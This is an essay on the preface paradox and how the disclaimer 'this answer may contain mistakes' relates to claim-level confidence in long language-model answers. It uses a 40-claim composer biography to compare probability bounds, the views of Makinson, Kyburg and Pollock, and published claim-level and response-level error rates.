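# Asserting Each Claim While Doubting the Whole: The Coherence and Scoring of Hedged Model Answers

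## How can every claim be probable when the whole answer probably contains an error?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often answer a factual question with several paragraphs of unqualified statements, then add that the answer may contain mistakes. Human authors do something similar when they take responsibility in a preface for any remaining errors. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a rational author can sincerely make every statement in a book and also say that it may contain errors. People who build and test language models face a practical version of this question when they decide whether to grade an answer statement by statement or as a whole.

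Suppose a user asks a model for the life of a minor twentieth-century composer. The model writes a biography containing 40 statements, such as where she was born, who taught her, and when her first symphony premiered. Its confidence in each one is 0.95. The biography ends with the notice "This answer may contain mistakes." Each statement is very likely true, but if the statements are independent, the chance that all 40 are true is only about one in eight.

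### The terms

Researchers call each such statement a claim, or an atomic claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on making long model answers more accurate, defines it as a coherent unit of content that someone can verify independently, such as "X was born in Y". In the pipeline of *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), a small OpenAI model splits the answer into statements of at most 15 words and replaces each pronoun with the name it refers to, so that a checker can look up each statement without the rest of the text.

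A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is the same whether or not a language model has inner states that count as credences. The number may come from the model's own report of its confidence or from a second system that checks the claim against the web, as long as somebody means to use it as a probability.

Belief is coarser than credence. On the account of full belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a person can only believe a statement, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. Philosophers disagree about how belief relates to credence. One simple proposal is that believing a claim means giving it a probability above some fixed threshold of at least one half, which van Eijck and Renne (2014) develop as a formal logic in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*. Assertion is the public act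 of putting a claim forward as true. People don't assert everything they believe, and when they lie, they assert things they don't believe.

The notice under the biography is a blanket disclaimer, which expresses doubt about the answer as a whole without identifying any particular claim as doubtful. "She probably studied in Paris" contains a local hedge, which expresses doubt about that claim only.

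A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, 80 per cent of the claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence should be true. *LoVeC* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to improve the confidence that models state in long answers, describes the main aim of such work as aligning confidence with factuality.

Calibration is a property of a long run of claims, and it doesn't determine how the errors are distributed across answers. Suppose the model writes 20 biographies like the composer's, containing 800 claims in all, and gives each claim a probability of 0.95. If the model is calibrated, about 40 of the claims are false. There might be two in each biography, so that none is free of error, or all 40 might be in one biography, with the other 19 perfect. The claim-by-claim record is the same in both cases.

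### What the notice might mean, and what it has to fit with

"May contain mistakes" is vague, and how much trouble it causes depends on what it means. At its weakest, it means that an error is possible, which anyone whose credence in even one of the claims is below 1 has to accept. It may instead mean that an error is more likely than not. It may also mean that there is an error somewhere among the 40 claims, which some authors say outright in their prefaces. Finally, it can be a disclaimer unrelated to likelihood, meaning that the writer vouches for none of the claims and readers rely on the biography at their own risk. A cautious publisher could print such a disclaimer over a text whose accuracy nobody doubts.

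People also mean different things by calling the combination incoherent. They may mean that it is logically inconsistent as a set of yes-or-no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a set of statements as consistent if there is a possible world in which all of them are true. The 40 claims are consistent with "an error is possible", and also with "an error is probable", since improbable things do happen. But after adding "at least one of these claims is false", no possible world makes all 41 statements true. Removing any one of the 40 claims makes the remaining 40 statements consistent again, because the removed claim can be the false one (provided that it does not follow from the others).

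Credences have a different standard, probabilistic coherence, which requires them to obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three axioms: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and when two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms allow a high credence in each of 41 statements that cannot all be true.

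Another question is whether someone can assert the 40 claims and also issue the notice without one undoing the other. *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson 2012) quotes a 1929 manuscript in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that nobody can say p and q and r, and that one of them is false, without self-contradiction. But one can be "nearly certain that one is false and nearly certain of each". If the notice means that the writer vouches for nothing, it raises only this problem about speech, which no calculation can settle. On the other readings, the notice states or implies something about how likely an error is, which a calculation can check.

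### Counting the errors

Start with the number of errors to expect. For each claim, write down 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. When the credence in the claim is p, the average value of that entry is 1 × (1 − p) + 0 × p, which is just 1 − p. The number of errors in the biography is the sum of the 40 entries, and the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. So

expected errors = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₄₀) = 40 × 0.05 = 2.

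This holds no matter how the errors depend on one another. If a mistake about her teacher would make three other claims wrong too, the expected number of errors is still 2.

The probability that the biography contains no error at all, its error-free probability, is harder to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that the probability of "A and B" is not a function of the probability of A and the probability of B. One also has to know how the two hang together. The usual shortcut is to assume independence, meaning that learning whether one claim is true leaves the probability of the others where it was. Under independence the credences multiply. Two claims are both true with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. By the fourteenth claim the product has dropped below one half, and for all 40 it is

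0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The chance of at least one error is then 0.87, which leaves the "one in eight" chance of no errors. If the errors are independent, every claim can be probable while the whole answer probably contains an error, because the small risks in 40 claims add up to a large one.

However, independence is a poor assumption for a biography. At the opposite extreme, a single mistake could make every claim false. For example, two composers may have the same name, and the model may have written about the wrong one. Suppose this is the only possible mistake, it has probability 0.05, and it would make all 40 claims false. (Real namesakes would share a few facts by chance.) Each claim still has probability 0.95, and the expected number of errors is still 0.05 × 40 = 2. But the claims are now either all true or all false, so the biography is entirely correct with probability 0.95.

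A mixture of shared and independent errors is more realistic. If the chance of the wrong composer is 0.03, and the claims otherwise fail independently at a rate that keeps each one's overall probability at 0.95, the probability of an error-free biography is about 0.42. The small risk of total failure more than triples the chance of a flawless biography because it concentrates in a few answers errors that would otherwise be scattered across many.

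Suppose instead that a process always gets exactly two of the 40 claims wrong, with every pair equally likely. Each claim is still false with probability 2/40, or 0.05, but the probability of an error-free text is zero. A writer who knew this about their own work could give each claim a credence of 0.95 and be certain that the text contained an error, without violating the axioms of probability.

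### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

These cases mark the ends of a range, and the range has a simple derivation. For the upper end: the biography is free of error only in circumstances where its weakest claim is true, so the error-free probability cannot exceed the smallest credence. For the lower end, compare the number of errors with a marker that is 1 if there is any error and 0 if there is none. In every possible circumstance the number of errors is at least as large as the marker, so its average must be at least as large too. The average of the marker is the probability of an error. Hence the probability of an error cannot exceed the expected number of errors, and

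max(0, 1 − expected errors) ≤ error-free probability ≤ smallest p.

The lower limit follows from a more general theorem that Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 and Ernest Adams built into a logic of probability: in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Here the premises are the 40 claims and the conclusion is their conjunction, the statement that they are all true. Makinson works out the case of two claims exactly. The improbability of "x and y" equals the improbability of x plus that of y, minus the probability that both are false, which the sum counts twice. Makinson calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, by analogy with the compression of digital images. Each use may lose some probability, but the loss is limited, and a careful reasoner can tolerate it when the premises are very probable and the rule is used only a few times.

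| Claims | Credence in each | Expected errors | Lowest error-free probability | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

The limits also show whether the notice is coherent. If the writer's credence in each claim of the biography is 0.99, the expected number of errors is 0.4, so the probability of at least one error is at most 0.4, however the errors depend on one another. A writer who adds "this probably contains an error" has therefore contradicted their own credences.

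If this writer bets at prices that match the credences, the fault leads to a guaranteed loss. Suppose the writer has credence 0.99 in each of the biography's 40 claims and credence 0.6 that there is an error somewhere. The writer should then regard one cent as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if a particular claim is false, and 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the biography contains any error. The writer sells one ticket on each claim, collecting 40 cents, and buys one ticket on the whole biography, which leaves the writer 20 cents down. If the biography has no errors, no ticket pays and the writer loses the 20 cents. If it has one error, the writer receives a dollar and owes a dollar, so the loss is still 20 cents. If it has several, the writer receives one dollar but owes a dollar for each error, so the loss is larger.

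With a credence of 0.95 in each of the 40 claims, the same notice, "this probably contains an error", is coherent but not required. The expected number of errors is 2, the lower limit on the probability of no errors is zero, and the credence in at least one error can be anywhere from 0.05 to 1. The notice fits if the errors are independent and clashes if the only risk is having the wrong composer. So a reader who trusts the writer to be coherent learns from the notice that some claims could be false while others are true, which the individual credences don't show.

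An answer's length matters as much as the confidence in each claim. The same notice would be wrong under a ten-claim answer at 0.95 per claim, because the probability of an error is at most one half. A company that attaches one fixed sentence to every answer, long or short, will find it hard to choose wording stronger than "an error is possible" that is right for all of them.

The test is sensitive to small differences in credence, and credences are rarely exact. If all one knows is that the credence in each of the 40 claims lies between 0.98 and 0.995, the expected number of errors is between 0.2 and 0.8, and saying that the answer probably contains an error no longer clearly contradicts those credences. Redundant claims also make the sum too high. If the biography includes both "she was born in Lyon" and "she was born in France", the second claim follows from the first and adds no risk.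 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Adams noticed the same weakness in the general theorem and corrected for it by giving irrelevant premises no weight. If ten of the 40 claims at 0.99 followed from the other 30, leaving them out would raise the lowest possible error-free probability from 0.6 to 0.7.

Third, the expected number of false units depends on whether the units are sentences or atomic claims. *LoVeC* notes that researchers attach confidence to both. A sentence that makes three claims, each with probability 0.95, is true only if all three are, so its own probability may be as low as 0.85. The probability that the text has no errors is the same either way, since a text has no false sentence exactly when it has no false claim.

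### One number for the claims, another for the answer

Compressing many credences into one score can easily obscure the difference between confidence in each claim and confidence in the whole answer. When a single number is needed, *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration* takes the mean or the minimum of the claim scores. In that paper, claim-level confidence is meant to support decisions such as whether to accept an answer or pass it to a human.

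For the composer's biography, both the mean and the minimum score are 0.95. The mean is the expected share of true claims. The minimum, which *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* offers as the alternative, is only an upper bound on the probability that the answer contains no errors. The biography reaches that bound if its claims are either all true or all false. If the claims are independent, a user who took 0.95 as the chance of an error-free answer would overestimate that chance by a factor of seven.

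Developers now tend to publish both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 4.5 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect on ChatGPT production traffic with browsing enabled, close to the rate in the composer's biography. Its responses were much shorter than the biography, with 7.2 correct claims on average, and 4.8 per cent of them contained a major incorrect claim. For the older model o3, the figures were 12.7 per cent of claims and 22.0 per cent of responses. Readers can't calculate one rate from the other, because the response rate counts only major errors.

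If the 4.5 per cent pools claims from all responses, gpt-5-thinking made about a third of an error per response, so at most about a third of its responses can have contained any error, major or minor. For o3, the average was more than one error per response, which puts no limit on the share of responses with an error. A year later, in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI measured both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one. The second count was no longer restricted to major errors.

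The credences behind the biography and its notice can therefore be coherent, and at 0.95 per claim this holds even if the notice means that an error is certain. But suppose that believing a claim means giving it a probability above 0.8, and that the errors are independent. Someone with these credences then believes each of the 40 claims, at 0.95, and also believes that at least one of them is false, at 0.87. Their credences are coherent but their beliefs are inconsistent, which is Makinson's preface paradox. The probabilities also don't determine whether 0.95 is high enough to state a claim without a hedge, or whether a grader should reward the biography for 38 true claims or fail it for two false ones.

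## Can it be rational to believe every claim and also that one of them is false?

In 1964 David Makinson, a graduate student, noticed an odd remark in the preface to R. L. Wilder's textbook on the foundations of mathematics. Wilder thanked his colleagues for their criticism and added that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein" were not their fault. Many authors accept the blame for any errors that may remain, which Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, regards as usually a social ritual. Wilder went further and admitted that there were errors. If he meant it, he believed each statement in his book and also that some of them were false.

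### Makinson's argument

The paper is three pages long. Its argument has five steps:

1. An author makes many assertions in a book, s₁ to sₙ, and believes each of them.
2. The author has written books before, and readers and reviewers found mistakes in them, among statements the author had believed at the time.
3. This experience is good evidence that the new book contains undetected mistakes too, so it is rational for the author to believe that not everything in it is true.
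4. To say that not everything in the book is true is to say that at least one of s₁ to sₙ is false, or in symbols ¬(s₁ & … & sₙ).
5. The author therefore believes s₁, …, sₙ and also ¬(s₁ & … & sₙ), and these statements cannot all be true.

The author seems to have done nothing wrong. Yet philosophers had commonly dismissed as absurd the idea that anyone could rationally hold logically incompatible beliefs, and this author even knows that the beliefs are incompatible. Makinson thinks the situation is common outside books too. A philosopher who says "all my present philosophical views are correct" sounds rash, and one who expects some of them to turn out wrong is only being honest. (Some later writers reject step 4 and read the preface so that it doesn't conflict with the book.)

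Makinson separates his puzzle from an older one by A. M. MacIver, about people who say things like "I believe that there is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong". MacIver's puzzle depends on words such as "could" and "may", so a good account of those words might solve it. The author in Makinson's puzzle uses no such word. By this distinction, the notice under the composer's biography, "This answer may contain mistakes", is an example of MacIver's puzzle. It is an example of the preface paradox only if it means that the biography does contain a mistake.

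Makinson's own tentative answer is that "it is rational to believe each of these statements" can mean two things. It can mean that each belief, taken singly, is rational, or it can make the stronger claim that the whole set of beliefs is rational, as when we judge somebody's position on a subject. The story of the author supports only the weaker claim, which Makinson finds a little surprising but not paradoxical. The paradox appears when we mistake the weaker claim for the stronger one. He concludes that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the collection is not, and that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them. He calls this consequence "remarkable and perhaps unwelcome" and doesn't say which beliefs the author should change.

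Philosophers often cite the paper for the opposite conclusion. Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, lists it among works that take the paradox to show that rationality does not always require consistency. Makinson has encouraged this reading. In 2012 he said the moral of his early paper was that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. He quoted the paper in support, but the quoted words come from the pages that set up the puzzle, before his answer to it. He also recalled the distinction between single beliefs and the set, but he now took it to mean that someone can be rational in accepting each statement and irrational in accepting their conjunction, and he no longer required the author to change anything.

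### The lottery and conjunction closure

The later reading brings Makinson close to Henry Kyburg, a philosopher of probability who had reached a similar position by a different argument. Kyburg presented his lottery paradox at a meeting in 1959 and published it in a 1961 book. It is a problem for the view that high probability is enough for rational belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* (2006) gives a small version with 100 tickets, exactly one winner, and a rule that permits belief in anything with a probability of at least 0.99. The rule permits the belief that ticket 1 will lose, which has a probability of 0.99, and the same belief about each of the other 99 tickets. It also permits the belief that one of the tickets will win, which is certain.

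So far we have a set of beliefs that cannot all be true, but no belief in a contradiction. Deriving one requires conjunction closure, also called agglomeration. This is the principle that anyone who rationally believes each of several statements may rationally believe all of them together. Applied to the hundred beliefs about tickets, it allows a rational belief that every ticket will lose. Applied again to that belief and the belief that one ticket will win, it allows a rational belief that every ticket will lose and one will win.

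Kyburg concluded that we must give up either the probability rule or conjunction closure, and he rejected closure. On his view, it is irrational to believe a single statement that cannot be true, but it can be rational to hold a set of beliefs that must include a falsehood. He later called the urge to conjoin everything one believes "conjunctivitis". He rejected the alternative of believing only what is certain because it would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

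The rules of the lottery guarantee that one of the hundred beliefs about tickets is false, but in the preface case the biographer only infers an error from experience, and all 40 claims about the composer may be true. A ticket holder also has the same evidence about every ticket, namely the odds, while the biographer may have a birth certificate for one claim and a concert programme for another. Suspending judgement about each ticket until the draw gives up little, though Makinson points out that this can have drawbacks, such as false hopes. An author who did the same for every claim in a book would have to discard most of what the research had established.

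The preface paradox also doesn't depend on a rule that high probability is enough for belief. The author reflects on past mistakes, imperfect checking and the record of other authors. So someone who solves the lottery paradox by rejecting that rule still has to solve the preface paradox.

### How many claims it takes

Richard Foley coined the term "Lockean thesis" for the view that it is rational to believe a statement when its probability reaches a fixed threshold. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) define a person's Lockean belief set as every statement φ with P(φ) ≥ λ. They set the threshold λ above one half, so that nobody believes both a statement and its negation. Larger sets of beliefs can still be inconsistent, and the minimum size of such a set can be calculated from λ.

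Suppose believing a statement requires a probability of at least 0.95. If a set of believed statements cannot all be true, at least one is false, so the expected number of false statements is at least 1. Each statement adds at most 0.05 to that number, so the set must contain at least 20 statements. That means at least 19 claims plus the disclaimer "at least one of these claims is false". Nineteen claims are enough only if each has a 0.05 chance of being false and no two are ever false together. The disclaimer's probability is then 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which just meets the threshold.

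It takes more claims when the errors are independent. If each claim has a probability of exactly 0.95, the probability of at least one error among n claims is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first reaches 0.95 at n = 59.

| Threshold | Fewest claims that can form an inconsistent believed set with the disclaimer | Claims needed if errors are independent and each claim is exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 |
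| 0.90 | 9 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 459 |

The composer's biography makes 40 claims, each with a probability of 0.95. If errors are independent, the probability that at least one claim is false is 0.87. With a threshold for belief of 0.95, the author believes every claim but not the disclaimer that at least one is false. The author also doesn't believe that the biography is free of error, which has a probability of 0.13, and so suspends judgement on the question. These beliefs are consistent, but they become inconsistent if we lower the threshold to 0.8, or keep it at 0.95 and add 19 more claims. With better research, it takes more claims to produce the inconsistency. If each claim had a probability of 0.99, an author with a threshold of 0.95 would need 299 independent claims before believing that at least one was false.

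Conjunction closure fails much sooner than consistency does. Two independent claims at 0.95 are both true with probability 0.9025, so the author already believes each of them without believing the pair. Flaminio and colleagues prove when this cannot happen. Let ψ be the strongest statement that a person believes. The belief set is closed under conjunction exactly when every possibility that ψ leaves open is more probable than all the possibilities that ψ excludes, taken together. (The theorem covers a finite number of possibilities, each with some probability.)

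The biography meets this condition if the only risk is that two composers with the same name were confused. The 40 claims are then either all true, with probability 0.95, or all false, so the author can believe them all together. So the Lockean thesis and conjunction closure are compatible here, but they clash when the risk of error is spread over many separate possibilities, as it usually is in a long text with many sources. A person whose strongest belief leaves n possibilities open needs a probability above n/(n + 1) for that belief, so closure requires near-certainty when many possibilities are open.

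### Betting on every cup

The arithmetic shows that a Lockean believer can end up with inconsistent beliefs. Foley argued that this inconsistency can be the best policy, which counters one possible reason for rejecting the Lockean thesis. In his example, which Clarke retells, ten cups stand on a table, and nine of them cover a pea. You predict for each cup whether it covers a pea, winning a dollar for each correct prediction and paying a dollar for each wrong one.

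Suppose nine of ten cups hide a pea, and you win a dollar for each right call and lose a dollar for each wrong one. If you say "pea" for every cup, you are right nine times and wrong once, so you are certain to win 8 dollars. If the rules let you skip a cup and you do so to avoid the certainty of being wrong, each of your nine bets is worth 80 cents on average, so you can expect 7.20. If you instead call one cup empty, you have one chance in ten of a perfect score and 10 dollars. Otherwise you make two mistakes and win 6, so the average is 6.40. The player who does best believes of each cup that it hides a pea, while knowing that one cup is empty.

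A higher penalty doesn't solve the consistency problem. If a mistake costs W dollars, each bet on "pea" is worth 0.9 − 0.1W dollars on average, so it pays to bet on all ten cups when W is below 9 and on none when W is above 9. No penalty makes betting on exactly nine cups better than both of these options.

David Christensen argues in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that logic constrains rational thought by requiring degrees of confidence to obey the axioms of probability, not by requiring all-or-nothing beliefs to be consistent and closed under logical implication. On this view, if the preface author's degrees of confidence obey those axioms, logic does not also require the author's beliefs to be consistent.

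*Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) starts from beliefs rather than credences. Its heroine loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods, and she has written a book whose preface says that at least one of its claims is false. Her Bayesian colleagues tell her to forget about belief and talk about probability, but she wants to know what credences are, why they should obey the probability axioms, and why the threshold for belief should be where it is. Easwaran scores her beliefs directly: each true belief gains R points, each false belief loses W points, and a statement she has no belief about scores zero. One set of beliefs dominates another if it scores at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. On this account, a rational person never has a dominated set of beliefs.

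If a statement has probability p, believing it adds pR − (1 − p)W to the score on average. This is positive when p is above W/(R + W), so that is the threshold for belief. Someone who believes every statement above the threshold, and none below it, has the best possible average score. No other set of beliefs can dominate hers, because a dominating set would have a higher average (as long as every situation has nonzero probability). This holds even when her beliefs are inconsistent.

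A threshold of 0.95 thus corresponds to treating one false belief as 19 times as bad as one true belief is good. Nineteen is also the smallest number of claims that can conflict with a believed disclaimer at that threshold, because 19 true beliefs are just enough to offset one false belief in the inconsistent set.

Fitelson's *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)* presents joint work with Easwaran that gives a related condition for when an inconsistency is tolerable. In this work, a person either believes or disbelieves each statement under consideration, and inaccuracy is the number of wrong judgements. A set of judgements is then dominated exactly when it includes a group in which at least half the judgements are wrong in every possible situation and more than half are wrong in at least one. Reversing every judgement in such a group makes the right ones wrong and the wrong ones right, so the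 number of errors never rises and sometimes falls. Conversely, if a rival set dominates, the judgements on which the two sets differ must form such a group.

Suppose somebody believes both "the composer was born in Lyon in 1902" and "the composer was not born in Lyon". If she was born in Lyon in another year, both beliefs are wrong. Otherwise, exactly one is wrong. This pair fails the test, and reversing both beliefs would improve it.

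The preface author meets this requirement. Each of the 40 claims, like the disclaimer, is more likely true than false, so in any group of them the expected number of errors is less than half the size of the group. That means that in at least one possible situation, fewer than half of them are wrong. The same reasoning explains a result reported in Fitelson's *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)*, that anyone who meets the requirement to believe what the evidence supports will also meet this one. Fitelson thinks philosophers who insist on consistency are driven to implausible accounts of evidence, but he also objects to giving up coherence requirements for belief altogether in response to the paradoxes.

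All these results depend on scoring each belief separately and adding up the scores. Suppose the owner of the cups also pays a bonus for a perfect score. Saying "pea" ten times can never win the bonus, while calling one cup empty wins it one time in ten. If the bonus is more than 16 dollars, calling one cup empty pays more on average. So the accuracy argument shows that inconsistency is rational for people who value each truth separately, but it doesn't show this for people who care mainly about getting everything right.

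### Do valid arguments still bind?

Clarke separates two reasons for wanting consistency. The reason he calls shallow is that inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so anyone who holds them is sure to fall short of the aim of avoiding error. The cups example answers this, since the best available policy can fall short of perfection. The reason he calls deep is that a valid argument is supposed to limit what anyone who accepts its premises can rationally believe. If rationality requires consistency, this is easy to explain, because anyone who believes the premises and denies the conclusion has inconsistent beliefs. But if rational people can have inconsistent beliefs, they can sometimes accept all the premises of a valid argument and deny its conclusion. We would then need another explanation of why other valid arguments are binding.

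The usual reply is that risk adds up over premises, as in the theorem of Suppes and Adams. An argument with a few very probable premises makes its conclusion probable, but one with hundreds of moderately probable premises may not. This is a good reply, although it allows a reader to hold beliefs that most people would find very strange. Suppose a reader believes any claim with a probability of at least 0.95, and gives exactly that probability to the claim that the composer was born in 1902 and to the claim that she died in 1971. It follows from the two dates that she died at 68 or 69, but the probability of that may be as low as 0.90. The reader may then believe both dates and suspend judgement about her age at death.

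The reader still can't deny the conclusion, because its negation has a probability of at most 0.10, far too low for belief. Someone who believes the premises of a valid argument and denies its conclusion has an inconsistent set of beliefs, and at a threshold of 0.95 such a set has at least 20 members. This is therefore possible only if the argument has at least 19 premises. For shorter arguments, the objection shows only that someone who believes the premises may sometimes withhold belief from the conclusion.

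The same count answers a worry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about paradoxes. Philosophers often state a paradox as a few plausible statements that cannot all be true, such as four about how beliefs get their justification, and argue about which to give up. But if inconsistent beliefs are tolerable, there seems to be no need to give up any. The encyclopedia suggests on Kyburg's behalf that inconsistency is a more serious problem in smaller sets. With four statements, the probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, so at least one statement has a probability of 0.75 or less of being true, and nobody with a threshold of 0.95 can believe all four.

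A case from Roy Sorensen is harder to answer. A logic student has to pick a hundred truths from a list in which every item is either a tautology (true by logic alone) or a contradiction. The student believes each answer but also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, it is a contradiction, and the student believes it. If none is wrong, the belief that at least one is wrong denies a conjunction of tautologies, so it is itself a contradiction. Either way, the student believes a single statement that cannot be true, which Kyburg meant to forbid. Probability can't justify the student's doubts, because they are about logic itself, and the axioms of probability assign 1 to every tautology and 0 to every contradiction. The probabilistic defence of the preface author therefore works for a biography but not for a long list of answers in pure logic.

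Makinson's 2012 paper gives the most careful version of the reply about risk. He calls conjunction "lossy" and gives a way to track the loss through a chain of reasoning. Each premise starts with its own improbability. Inferring something from a single statement leaves that figure unchanged, while conjoining two statements adds their figures. The final figure is an upper limit on the improbability of the conclusion.

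Makinson gives similar limits for several other rules of inference, but no such limit exists for the rule that lets a reasoner add new premises. Adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion in ordinary deductive logic, but in uncertain reasoning it can reduce the probability of a likely conclusion to zero. For example, a composer who studied in Paris very probably spoke French, but if we add the premise that she spoke no French, the probability that she did is zero.

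The running total of improbabilities also addresses an old worry about inconsistency, that classical logic lets anyone derive any statement from inconsistent premises. Such a derivation uses premises that cannot all be true, so their improbabilities add up to at least 1. The conclusion's probability is then guaranteed only to be at least zero, which is true of any statement, so a reasoner who keeps the total will see that the argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

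Makinson suggests tolerating a known inconsistency when the smallest group of beliefs that cannot all be true is large and removing the conflict would require a lot of effort or sacrifice. He admits that no exact number marks the boundary. He considers three ways out for a book's author. Dropping the admission of error would go against experience. Cutting claims until the rest were safe would leave "a very slim book indeed". If the claims in the composer's biography are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, an author who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of having made no mistake could keep only one. The third option is to check every claim repeatedly, which Makinson recommends for as long as the effort and expense are bearable. If checking could raise the probability of each of the 40 claims to 0.999, the probability of a biography with no errors would be about 0.96. An author who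 stops before then, because the archive is closed or the money has run out, may keep the inconsistent beliefs but should be sparing in combining them into larger claims.

Philosophers disagree about this. Martin Smith, in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure* (2022), defends conjunction closure with a theory on which justification depends on whether a belief's falsity would be abnormal, given the evidence, and call for an explanation, rather than on high probability. A lottery ticket's winning needs no explanation, so nobody is justified in believing beforehand that a particular ticket will lose. A false entry in a well-sourced biography may well need one. Closure then implies, awkwardly, that an author who has this sort of justification for each claim in a book also has it for believing that the book contains no mistakes.

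Some arguments from accuracy count against tolerating inconsistent beliefs. In *Getting Accurate about Knowledge*, Carter and Goldstein start from the principle that making a person's evidence more accurate never reduces what the person knows, and derive that nobody can be justified in believing a set of mutually inconsistent claims. Littlejohn (2024) defends a limited version of the opposite view. He argues that, on at least one important notion of belief, a thinker can rationally hold beliefs while knowing that they entail a contradiction. He allows that people who disagree about consistency may have different notions of belief in mind.

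## Can the claims and the disclaimer be read so that they do not conflict?

Some philosophers deny that a rational preface author has inconsistent beliefs. They argue variously that the author should not really believe that there is an error, that the disclaimer does not contradict the claims, or that believing a claim takes more than giving it a high probability. They had in mind people writing long books. A model's answer usually makes few enough claims to list, and researchers have measured how often such claims are false. None of these philosophers discusses language models, so the composer's biography, with its 40 claims and a credence of 0.95 in each, is a new test of their accounts.

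### Giving up the belief that there is an error

John Pollock (1986), in a paper with the same title as Makinson's, describes an author whose friend, a probability theorist, remarks that such a long and interesting book almost certainly contains a falsehood. The friend infers that the author has no right to believe anything in it. This inference relies on a principle that Pollock himself accepts and calls collective defeat. When we have equally good reasons for several conclusions that cannot all be true, the reasons cancel out and we should accept none of the conclusions. Pollock uses the principle to explain why nobody should believe, before the draw, that a particular lottery ticket will lose. Applied to a book, it would leave the author with no beliefs about the subject, which Pollock thinks is plainly wrong.

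Pollock tries to resolve the conflict by comparing it with the gambler's fallacy. Before six tosses of a fair coin, the probability of at least one tail is 63/64. A gambler who has seen five heads and infers from that figure that the last toss will be tails is mistaken, because the probability of at least one tail is now only 1/2. Pollock thinks the author's friend reasons in the same way. If errors in the biography are independent, the probability of at least one is 0.87. But once we take 39 of the 40 claims to be true, there is an error only if the fortieth is false, and the probability of that is 0.05. So accepting the claims weakens the reason for believing there is an error. In a lottery, by contrast, if every ticket but one has lost, the last one must have won.

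The author seems to be using the claims to defend the claims. Pollock replies that a reason to distrust some evidence takes precedence over a reason to deny what the evidence suggests. In his example, a lamp shines green when a room is safe and white when it is full of poison gas. The gas is green, so the white lamp also looks green through the window. If a camera next to the lamp shows that it is white, we conclude that the room is full of gas and stop trusting the view through the window, rather than treating the two sightings as cancelling out. In the same way, the claims discredit the statistic about books, and the author may believe that every claim is true.

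Doerpmund (2013), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, objects that this reasoning would also make us give up beliefs we ought to keep. If a lottery has a million tickets and one draw in a hundred has no winner, the probability that somebody has won is 0.99. But if every ticket except yours has lost, yours has only about one chance in ten thousand of having won, because this is far more likely to be a draw without a winner. By Pollock's rules we should therefore stop believing that somebody has won and conclude that all the tickets lost. The same argument applies to any statement that is less than certain, since we can always divide it into many unlikely ways of being true.

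One could repair the rules by preventing improbable assumptions from discrediting anything, such as the assumption that 39 particular claims in the biography are all true, which has a probability of only 0.14. But as Doerpmund points out, the repaired rules would no longer distinguish the book from the lottery, and the author would be in the same position the friend left them in.

Measured error rates show the problem with Pollock's answer. Suppose a tester checks a thousand biographies like the composer's and finds at least one error in 870 of them. Someone who followed Pollock would still conclude that each biography was flawless, and would be wrong 870 times.

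Keith Lehrer also advises authors not to accept that one of their beliefs is false. As Doerpmund summarises his reasoning, Lehrer's ideal is to accept every truth and reject every falsehood by some rational method, and an author who accepts that one of their beliefs is false is certain to fall short of it. Lehrer thinks a sensible person may refuse a policy that guarantees failure, but he allows that other policies may be just as rational.

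How attractive this refusal is depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.8, which means that a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good. Believing the biography's disclaimer then adds about a third of a true belief to the author's average score. Refusing to believe it preserves a 0.13 chance of having no false beliefs on the subject, which is worth it for anyone who would give up three true beliefs to have no false ones. In a book with 400 such claims, the chance of having no false beliefs is about one in 800 million. Lehrer's advice is therefore far more attractive for a model's short answer than for the books he was writing about.

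### When the track record counts against the claims

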